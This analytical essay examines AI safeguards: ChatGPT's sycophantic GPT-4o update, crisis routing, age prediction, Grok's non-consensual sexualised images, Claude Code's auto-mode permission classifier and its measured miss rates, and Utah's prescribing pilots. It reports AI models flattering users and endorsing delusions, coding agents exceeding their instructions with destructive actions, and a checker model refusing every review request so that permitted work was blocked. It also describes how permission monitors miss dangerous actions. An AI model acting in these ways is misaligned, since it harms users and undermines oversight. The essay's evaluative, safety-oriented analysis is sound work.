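Individual ChatGPT users can't negotiate over its safeguards as a bank or the Pentagon can. They can only complain, leave or go to court. From 2025 OpenAI added protections to ChatGPT for people in distress and for teenagers, and some adults protested that the company was making their choices for them. In January 2026, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, drew complaints that its safeguards were too weak when people used it to make sexualised pictures of others without their consent.

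### Flattery and lawsuits

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the new version praised almost any idea a user had, and even supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI announced on 29 April that it had withdrawn the update. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it collects feedback. People often like being agreed with, so training a model on their immediate reactions can make it more pleasant but less safe.

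By March 2026 OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that the chatbot discussed suicide methods with him more than 200 times. OpenAI listed the lawsuits among the main risks to its business in a document for investors.

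OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards could break down in long conversations. It also said that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content it should have, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious the content was.

When these safeguards fail, the person hurt is often the user, whereas a weapons filter mainly protects other people. That strengthens the case for letting adults decide how much protection they want, but someone in a crisis may not be able to make that decision well, and a 13-year-old may be even less able to.

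### What OpenAI measured

In October 2025 OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which estimates how many users show signs of crisis and gives test results for a new version of GPT-5, the model that had replaced GPT-4o as the default.

| Sign of crisis | Users showing it in a given week | Fall in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Answers meeting OpenAI's standard in automated tests, previous GPT-5 → new GPT-5 |
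|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users by September 2026. If these rates still held, about 1.5 million people a week would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and that some users appear in more than one row.

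OpenAI's headline claim, based on its own estimates for recent traffic, was that undesired answers had fallen by 65% to 80%. The psychiatrists and psychologists who compared more than 1,800 answers found smaller improvements, even though they compared the new model with the older GPT-4o. They reviewed different conversations, so the results needn't match, but I would trust the clinicians' figures more as a measure of good care, if only because OpenAI wrote the standard used in its automated tests.

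The clinicians belonged to a network that OpenAI had assembled, and they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI also published the reductions without the starting rates, so a 52% fall could take the share of undesired answers from 40% to 19% or from 4% to 2%. OpenAI chose hard cases and says in an addendum to the model's system card that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

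### Switching models in mid-conversation

On 2 September 2025 OpenAI said it was starting to send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model. It said this model applied safety guidelines more consistently (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). The announcement said this could happen whichever model the user had picked. On 27 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system might switch models mid-conversation on "sensitive and emotional topics" (Wu, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 2026).

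OpenAI had therefore announced the policy before people protested it, but users who hadn't read the post had no reason to expect the model to change partway through a chat. Turley's description also sounds much broader than acute distress, since many ordinary conversations are emotional.

Such a system will switch many people who are in no danger. OpenAI admits it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real crises. If a detector caught 90% of the 0.15% of users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning, and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, only about one in eight flagged users would be showing those signs.

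OpenAI may see wrongly switching a user to another model as a minor problem, because the user still gets an answer from a capable model. It matters more to a novelist who has spent weeks getting GPT-4o to write grief in a certain voice, or to someone who talks to GPT-4o every night. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, paraphrases one complaint that ChatGPT ignored the user's choice of model and used whatever it liked.

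A later safeguard seems to have bothered people less. In 2026 OpenAI began using safety summaries to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. In everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful preference between answers written with and without them. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how the few people whose conversations raise safety concerns feel about the summaries.

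### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it for paying users within days. It removed the model again on 13 February 2026. People protested both times under the hashtag #keep4o. The August protest began before the switching, so protesters can't have been objecting to that safeguard yet.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of that first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and 13% described depending on it for work or similar tasks, with some overlap. One user called losing the model without notice "a huge blow to business", and another mourned a friend they hadn't been able to say goodbye to.

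Lai also found that about 52% of posts using words such as "forced" demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. Lai argues that taking away the choice helped turn private grievances into a collective protest. This is plausible, but the 52% comes from only 31 posts, and calling a change "forced" is already close to complaining about one's rights.

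Wu's larger study covers 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, and so includes the switching and the final removal. A language model sorted the intelligible posts by their main subject:

| Main subject | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| How OpenAI responded and communicated, and whether to trust it | 15.3% |
| Experiences with GPT-4o, including companionship and loss | 14.9% |
| Users' rights and the governance of AI | 9.7% |
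| What made GPT-4o distinctive | 9.5% |
| Switching, safety mechanisms and other changes to the model's behaviour | 7.9% |
| Notice, timing and replacement | 6.7% |

Most of the remaining posts were calls to action or fitted no category. Nearly twice as many posts were mainly about OpenAI's conduct and candour as about the switching and other interventions. But each post was assigned only one main subject, so a complaint about secret switching could have been counted under either. The 6,270 accounts also averaged about ten posts each, and people who were glad of the safeguards had little reason to use the hashtag.

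The objections need different remedies. A visible notice of the switch would help users who object to not being told, much as it helped when Anthropic stopped hiding its restriction on Fable 5. It would not help users who miss GPT-4o or those who think that talking about a dead parent shouldn't trigger any safeguard.

OpenAI conceded something to each group. When it announced the final removal of GPT-4o, OpenAI (2026) said it was working on "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses", a complaint about the safeguards themselves. It offered people who missed the model's manner new settings for warmth and enthusiasm. It also gave 15 days' notice, compared with almost none for the first removal in August. According to ITPro, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reassured users after the first removal about how the company would handle another. Fifteen days may still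 seem short to someone who has built a business around the model.

OpenAI justified the removal partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This figure understates its popularity among people who could choose it. If 5% of users paid for ChatGPT and only they had access, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. That is still a small group, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that they were angry partly about the newer model's colder personality.

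Some observers see the attachment as a reason to retire the model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to fight its removal. This argument has some merit, but it also makes it easy to dismiss any complaint. Lai's data include complaints from people who were attached to the model and from people who had simply lost a tool that worked.

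Because of the protests, OpenAI kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months. The protests don't seem to have slowed ChatGPT's overall growth, and few of the posts in Wu's study were mainly about moving to an alternative. Neither study can show how many protesters eventually left.

### Guessing a user's age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on 20 January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says the system bases its prediction on how old the account is, when and how the user is active, and the age they gave. If the user's age is uncertain, the system applies the protections for minors, which reduce content such as graphic violence and sexual or violent role play.

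ChatGPT soon placed some adults in the teenage version, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that they worried about their privacy if they tried to leave it. To do so, they may have to give a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside company. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days and OpenAI never receives it. Adults who don't want to verify their age can stay in the teenage version. But ChatGPT can move an account there after years of adult use, even if its owner gave a date of birth, and verification isn't available on every account.

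OpenAI hasn't published an error rate. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. With about 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be about 12 million misclassified minors. The Next Web, citing the Financial Times, reports an error rate of about 10% in internal tests, without separating minors classed as adults from adults classed as minors.

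The number of adults affected could be much larger. Suppose ChatGPT has 900 million adult users and 100 million minors, and the system misclassifies 10% of each group. It would treat 10 million minors as adults and 90 million adults as minors. Since 90 million minors would be classified correctly, half the people in the teenage version would be adults. The real error rate for adults may be far lower, but a system that defaults to the teenage version when a user's age is unclear will, by design, make more of these mistakes.

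That is probably the right choice for most of the content involved. An adult mistakenly given the teenage version loses some role play and perhaps some privacy, while a child given the adult version loses protections that might matter a great deal, and the family may not find out. OpenAI also has a legal incentive to choose this way, since an adult annoyed by the restrictions is less likely to sue than the family of a child who was harmed.

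Independent tests suggest that some minors would be hard to detect. In *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates products for children, describes sending about 1,000 prompts over seven days from several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. The prompts were about puberty, middle-school homework and needing lifts from parents. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged that the user was 13, yet no account moved to the teenage version. A week may be too short for a system that uses long-term habits to estimate age, but a child's statement that they are 13 is likely to be the best evidence available.

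### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Parents who link their account to their child's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive alerts in some high-risk situations. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI put these and other protections into a separate experience for users aged 13 to 17, which it described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). It also added alerts about eating disorders and said that ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

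Common Sense Media ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after, and rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for under-18s. Child psychiatrists had decided beforehand that 201 of its mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. On accounts registered to 13-year-olds, the responses changed as follows:

| What the response included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
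| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| A hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The share of responses to prompts about suicide and self-harm that named a hotline fell from 88% to 77%. Yet ChatGPT gave crisis resources for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, none of which needed them. Common Sense Media worries that teenagers who see many needless referrals will stop reading them, as people ignore alarms that often go off for no reason.

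The comparison can't show that the new version caused the decline, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. The clinical reviewers also thought much of the advice was sound, and sometimes better than before. ChatGPT consistently refused explicit sexual role play.

The alerts did worse. Testers linked more than a dozen new accounts to parents, then discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating explicitly for up to an hour, but no parent received an alert. OpenAI explained that alerts don't work until accounts have been linked for about three hours. Some of the test accounts hadn't been linked that long, but others had. In the longer rounds of testing, parents received four alerts. The two sent before the launch came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and the two sent after the launch came within an hour of it.

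More alerts wouldn't always be better. One of the testers' fictional teenagers lived with an abusive father, and an alert could endanger a real child in that situation. A false alarm might also make a parent trust a teenager less, or lead the teenager to take the next problem to a chatbot their parents don't know about. Still, a parent who has switched on alerts will reasonably assume that nothing is wrong if none arrive. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that parents wouldn't be able to see how little had changed. If parents rely on the alerts and watch their children less closely, unreliable alerts could be worse than none.

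In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, Elgan (2026) makes the opposite complaint to GPT-4o's defenders, arguing that the launch proves OpenAI knows how to make its chatbot less harmful and chooses not to do so for adults. Some of the protections, such as not implying that the software has feelings, would probably suit adults too. Applying all of them to everyone would end the mistakes about users' ages, but it would also give every adult the restrictions that misclassified adults complain about.

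### The postponed adult version

OpenAI also intended to use age prediction to relax its rules for adults. In October 2025 Altman announced that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. After criticism, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*).

OpenAI first planned the feature for December, then for early 2026. In January its own wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed it, according to The Decoder, because they feared emotional dependence and thought minors would get access. The Next Web reports that when engineers trained models on sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were difficult to filter out. Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for so little revenue.

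In March 2026 OpenAI postponed the feature indefinitely, saying it first wanted to study the long-term effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment. In September the feature still had no launch date and the existing restrictions remained in place, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). Adults who wanted the feature went without it partly because OpenAI couldn't reliably tell them from children.

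### Grok's image tool

In late December 2025, users of X, Musk's social network, began asking Grok to undress people in photographs others had shared. Grok often posted an altered picture in reply. Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* notes that the people in the pictures included children.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. It examined a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million and scaled up the results. The figure for children is based on roughly 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it about 20% too high or too low. The 3 million figure doesn't measure the number of victims, and the group couldn't tell how many images started from a photograph of a real person because it didn't examine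 the prompts.

xAI's first response, on 9 January, was to limit image requests on X to paying subscribers. Payment makes users easier to identify, but it does nothing to stop them from making the same pictures, and the British government objected that X had turned the ability into a premium service. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day and Malaysia followed a day later. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January. Two days later, X said that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. California's attorney general and the European Commission also opened investigations that month. Indonesia and Malaysia restored access within weeks, after the company promised better safeguards.

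This filter was easy to justify by the same reasoning that applies to others. Wrongly blocking a request might stop someone from putting themselves in a swimsuit for a joke, while missing a harmful one could let a user humiliate a stranger or create an illegal image of a child. The choices behind ChatGPT's protections for distressed users are much harder, because a wrong intervention can also hurt someone who is already struggling.

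### How users, regulators and customers responded

The loudest protests about ChatGPT's stricter treatment came from devoted users, who stood to lose something they valued and could complain to the company. Many of the people Grok harmed had never used it, so they couldn't protect themselves by cancelling a subscription, which helps to explain why governments stepped in. Officials could also see Grok's pictures on a public website, whereas ChatGPT's failures happened in private conversations and came to light mainly when families sued.

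Business pressure had uneven effects. Investors helped to stop OpenAI's erotic feature before anyone had used it, but Grok's troubles did not deter the Pentagon, a very large customer. Pete Hegseth announced on 12 January, the day Ofcom opened its investigation, that the Pentagon would bring Grok onto its networks. The Pentagon was buying a tool for its own staff, and weak protection for the public evidently concerned it less than the limits on military use in Anthropic's contract, which it was then trying to remove.

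Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, judging both products by their possible effects on children, lists Grok as an unacceptable risk and an earlier version of ChatGPT as a high risk. After testing the version that OpenAI built for teenagers, the group lowered ChatGPT's rating to unacceptable as well.

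## Coding agents: approval prompts and their replacement

Unlike ChatGPT's users, programmers who use coding agents can usually switch off the safeguard that annoys them most, a prompt asking them to approve the agent's next action. Many do, and others leave the prompts on and approve almost everything. In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing the prompts in its coding tool, Claude Code, with a classifier that allows or blocks actions by itself. The company argues that the classifier is at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. Its evidence for this is fairly good, but is much less informative about users who read the prompts carefully.

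### What the prompts cost

A coding agent works in a loop of reading files, editing one, running the tests and reading the errors. Some steps can do lasting damage, such as deleting a folder or sending private data to an outside server. In Manual mode, the default until August, Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*. It shows the user the action and waits for an answer.

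Answering an approval prompt takes a few seconds, so 100 prompts might use up ten minutes of a programmer's day. Agents can lose more time waiting for an answer. If an agent stops for permission two minutes into its user's hour-long meeting, it does nothing for the other 58 minutes. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledged in March that users couldn't start a large task and walk away.

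Frequent prompts also make users pay less attention to each one. *Claude code 新手篇 8.5* (timwei, 2026), a beginner's guide in Chinese, repeats a joke that programmers have become "Yes engineers" and quotes Anthropic's advice: "After the tenth approval you're clicking through rather than reviewing." In a small study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them.

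*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was only slightly lower among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61%) than among the rest (67%). Reviewing code can miss harm done by these actions, because a command can delete or leak something without leaving any trace in the finished code.

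Anthropic has much more usage data, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure by itself doesn't show that users are careless, because most commands are harmless. If 97 of every 100 commands are safe, a user who judges every prompt correctly will also approve 97%.

Anthropic's comparison with plans is more informative. Claude Code can write a plan before it changes anything, and users approve only 61% of these plans, so they evidently push back when they read something closely. But the menu has users request changes to a plan by rejecting it and continuing to plan, so many of the rejections are probably ordinary editing rather than objections to something dangerous.

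Plans are also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most approval prompts show only a bare one-line command, while plans and previews of edits give the user far more information. A prompt to run a script may show only the script's name, but approving it authorises everything inside. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them, and automatic approval to 80.

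A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with approval prompts switched off, even though one way to do this is a setting called "dangerously skip permissions". By June, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of those rules allowed almost anything. This was sensible for some users, who ran the agent in an isolated environment where a mistake couldn't reach anything important, but the prompts no longer protected the rest.

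### How auto mode decides

Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced as an option in March, is meant to interrupt users less often while keeping some checks. Claude Code can read files and edit those inside the project folder without a review, since version control makes edits there easy to inspect. A classifier reviews most other actions before they run. It allows routine ones, such as installing software that the project already lists, and blocks those that look destructive, hard to reverse or aimed outside the user's own systems.

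The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to allow an action. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

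timwei describes a typical block. Claude had failed to upload the guide to the code-hosting site GitHub, and it tried to look through saved login details to find out why. Auto mode blocked the search. Claude then gave timwei two commands to run by hand, and they solved the problem.

The classifier works in two stages. A quick check blocks whenever it is in doubt, and a slower check then reasons about whatever the quick one flagged. Anthropic published these error rates in March:

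| Test set | Error measured | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' real work | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check lets through nearly all the harmless actions that the quick check had stopped, but also some of the dangerous ones. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", but it is based on only 52 cases, so from sampling error alone the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also include only actions that an employee rejected or somebody later flagged. They therefore exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may be worse at catching.

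In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as approved by the user. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change it found did more harm than good.

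The false positives are less of a problem than in a chatbot. An agent on a long task may well encounter one, but it usually only has to try again, and the user may never notice. The classifier can therefore reasonably block actions that are only modestly suspicious.

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what auto mode replaces. Auto mode is a large improvement for someone who had switched the prompts off, but Anthropic conceded in March that it is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. The decision to make it the default therefore depended on how carefully people actually check.

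### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it.

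The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, which blocked 937, or 89%. The published totals also show how often the two agreed:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If Claude Code had required approval from both the tester and the classifier, it would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the classifier stopped alone, and the testers would still have had all the interruptions.

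Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue probably explains much of this drop, but part of it may have occurred because testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts. Fatigue within a session can't explain most of the failures, because testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early on. They may have arrived with the habit of clicking yes, or found the commands hard to read.

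The testers had less reason to be careful than ordinary users do. They weren't working on their own code, so losing a folder wouldn't have hurt them, and they were presumably keen to finish. A developer who knows a project well might also spot a command that makes no sense there. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas an agent's real mistakes often look like reasonable next steps.

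These differences probably don't account for the whole gap. To match the classifier, developers on their own projects would have to catch dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did. Some careful people may manage that, but the study reports only averages, so it can't show how many.

Anthropic's account of the study also omits how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions. Buyers need that number because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The March figure of 0.4% suggests that auto mode would have blocked few, but it comes from the work of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic sells the product, chose the planted commands or had the vendor choose them, and published the result to announce a decision it had already made.

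Regardless of how the testers behaved, prompts also can't catch dangerous commands in sessions where they are turned off. If such commands are spread evenly across sessions, a quarter of which start with prompts off, users who read every prompt perfectly would still catch only 75% of them, less than the 83% that auto mode caught in March. Auto mode has this advantage only if the people who had turned prompts off switch to it. Anthropic doesn't switch them automatically, and asks them at most once whether they want to.

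The results also raise a doubt about returning to manual approval after repeated blocks, because this leaves the actions that the classifier flagged as most suspicious to a person, who may judge them less accurately. People will probably pay more attention to a rare prompt that follows several visible blocks than to the hundredth prompt of the day, but Anthropic hasn't published a test of this.

### Evidence from real sessions and outside tests

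Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

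Because the comparison covers only flagged sessions, it can't show which mode is safer overall. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful, and the safety systems flag all 63. If they also flag 937 harmless sessions in Manual mode and 2,562 in auto mode, perhaps because auto mode sessions are longer, the seriously harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% in Manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though the two modes are equally safe.

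Users also chose their own mode at that time. Anthropic recommended, and still recommends, that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anyone who followed that advice used Manual mode for the work where a mistake would count as serious, which could make Manual mode look dangerous even if the prompts worked well.

Anthropic also commissioned tests against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found weaknesses that Anthropic then worked to fix, and the classifier's miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the improvement was on attacks Anthropic had never seen. In a test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude through hostile content succeeded in auto mode. Auto mode explains little of that result, because the same attacks worked only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models with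 prompts off and no additional safeguards.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, tested auto mode on tasks designed to leave the limits of the user's permission unclear. It found that auto mode missed far more than Anthropic's 17%.

A later study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), explains much of the difference. It tested the automatic checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. All three allowed most actions that exceeded the user's permission and blocked some permitted ones. But for 132 of the 143 actions that exceeded permission, the limit appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, an agent might delete a colleague's old files because the user asked it to delete old files without saying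 whose.

When the researchers added the missing limits to the requests, both kinds of error fell sharply. The agents themselves also improved, proposing no forbidden action in 384 reruns. These are best-case results, because the added sentences stated the rules that defined a correct answer. They still suggest that one sentence at the start can protect users more than dozens of approvals later. In Claude Code, the classifier treats a limit such as "don't push" as a reason to block an action, but the limit can get lost when the tool condenses a long conversation, so a permanent rule in the settings is safer.

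Ordinary users may not write such good limits. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that the participants wrote stopped less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decision to a model. Writing good rules requires foreseeing what an agent might do, which people also seem to find hard.

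A more capable model is not always a better checker. When Yang and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 as the checker for Claude Code, it refused all 197 requests to examine an action more closely. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, so almost no actions that should have been blocked got through. However, in one set of tasks, the number of permitted actions wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134 out of 224. Over-refusal usually annoys a person asking a question, but here it stopped an agent from doing its job.

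Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual subscribers and teams from 14 August. According to timwei, an update on 25 September extended this to every plan. Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for complying with US health-privacy law still start in Manual mode. The documentation warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations.

### How supervision changes with experience

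People had been giving Claude Code more freedom well before the default changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

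Anthropic interprets the gradual rise in automatic approval as a sign of growing trust. It thinks experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and would be a sensible way to supervise a mostly reliable agent.

But the same curve could appear even if no user's behavior changed. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users always approve automatically and the other 80 never do. If all 20 stay and 50 of the others stop using the tool, 20 of the remaining 50 users approve automatically. The share has risen from 20% to 40% because other users left, even though no one has come to trust the agent more.

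This is a serious possibility. Anthropic's study, published on 18 February, covered people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users probably differed from the average newcomer from the start. The default setting also matters, as Anthropic acknowledges. Everyone began in Manual mode, so some of the rise may come from people who wanted automatic approval all along but took time to set it up.

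*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that individuals change. The study followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Since these were the same people, the rise can't come from sceptics dropping out. Approval of pull requests written by humans fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

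The reviewers also left about 22% fewer comments on the code by the end. Yu and colleagues think this points to habit more than to well-founded trust, but the agents' code could equally have improved and needed fewer comments. The study shows that an individual's reliance can grow, but it had no direct measure of code quality, so it can't show whether the growth is deserved. It also covers only 2025, and judging a pull request takes more thought than answering an approval prompt.

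The rise in interruptions is better evidence that users are paying attention than the rise in automatic approval, but it is weaker evidence of safety. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in when the agent misunderstood the task, but only 34% when it was about to run a risky command. People seem to watch mainly whether the work is going in the right direction. A destructive command can also finish before anyone can interrupt it, so irreversible actions still need to be checked first.

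Developers in that survey who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they used no more safeguards than others. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. This may be because heavy users hear about more problems, although the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The developers reported their own habits, so the true rates could be higher.

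The developers were clearer about what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy. They wanted reliability, but in more than half of their answers they also asked for limits on what the agent could do, a clear view of what it was doing, or a way to undo it. Auto mode provides some of those limits. Users who can restore their files don't need to trust the agent or the classifier as much.

Auto mode has been the default for new users since August, so the share of sessions without manual approval has become a poor measure of trust. The share of new users who switch to Manual mode would be a better measure, but Anthropic hasn't published it.

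### The claimed gain in output

Anthropic says that its Team and Enterprise users who work in auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. Some gain is likely, since an agent that doesn't wait for permission can keep working while its user is in a meeting or asleep. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight in auto mode and reviews the finished pull requests in the morning.

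The figure can't show that auto mode caused the whole increase. These customers chose auto mode before it became the default, and the keenest users of coding agents were probably the first to switch. If they already produced ten pull requests a week while their colleagues produced eight, they would have been 25% ahead before auto mode existed. Salerno and colleagues cite a field study at Microsoft by Murphy-Hill and colleagues, which linked the adoption of coding agents to a lasting rise in merged pull requests. That supports the claim that agents increase output, but it doesn't separate the effect of removing prompts from the effect of having an agent. A trial that randomly assigned teams to one mode or the other could separate them.

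The number of pull requests is also a rough measure of useful work, because an agent can split one change into three or produce code that someone has to rewrite a month later. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time.

Someone also has to review the additional code. Although 83% of the developers said agents reduced their workload, 63% found at least half of the supervision tasks they were asked about very or extremely demanding, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with what agents write. A team with time to spare will benefit from a quarter more pull requests, but reviewers on a team that is already behind may start to approve them as automatically as they once approved commands, and the number shipped would still go up.

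## Utah's AI prescribing pilots: oversight that loosens in stages

Utah decides how closely doctors must watch two AI systems that prescribe medicine, whereas programmers mostly choose for themselves how closely to watch a coding agent. The state plans to require less review as each system builds a record. Doctronic, a New York startup, renews existing prescriptions, and Nolla Health has issued new ones for acne since October 2026. Doctronic's early results are fairly reassuring about routine mistakes, but neither system will have served enough patients to rule out rare, serious ones by the time doctors no longer check every case.

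### How Utah waives its rules

Prescribing medicine requires a licence, which software can't hold. In 2024 Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can change how a rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the agency that regulates the industry must also agree. Earlier agreements covered a mental-health app for teenagers and a tool for diagnosing dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

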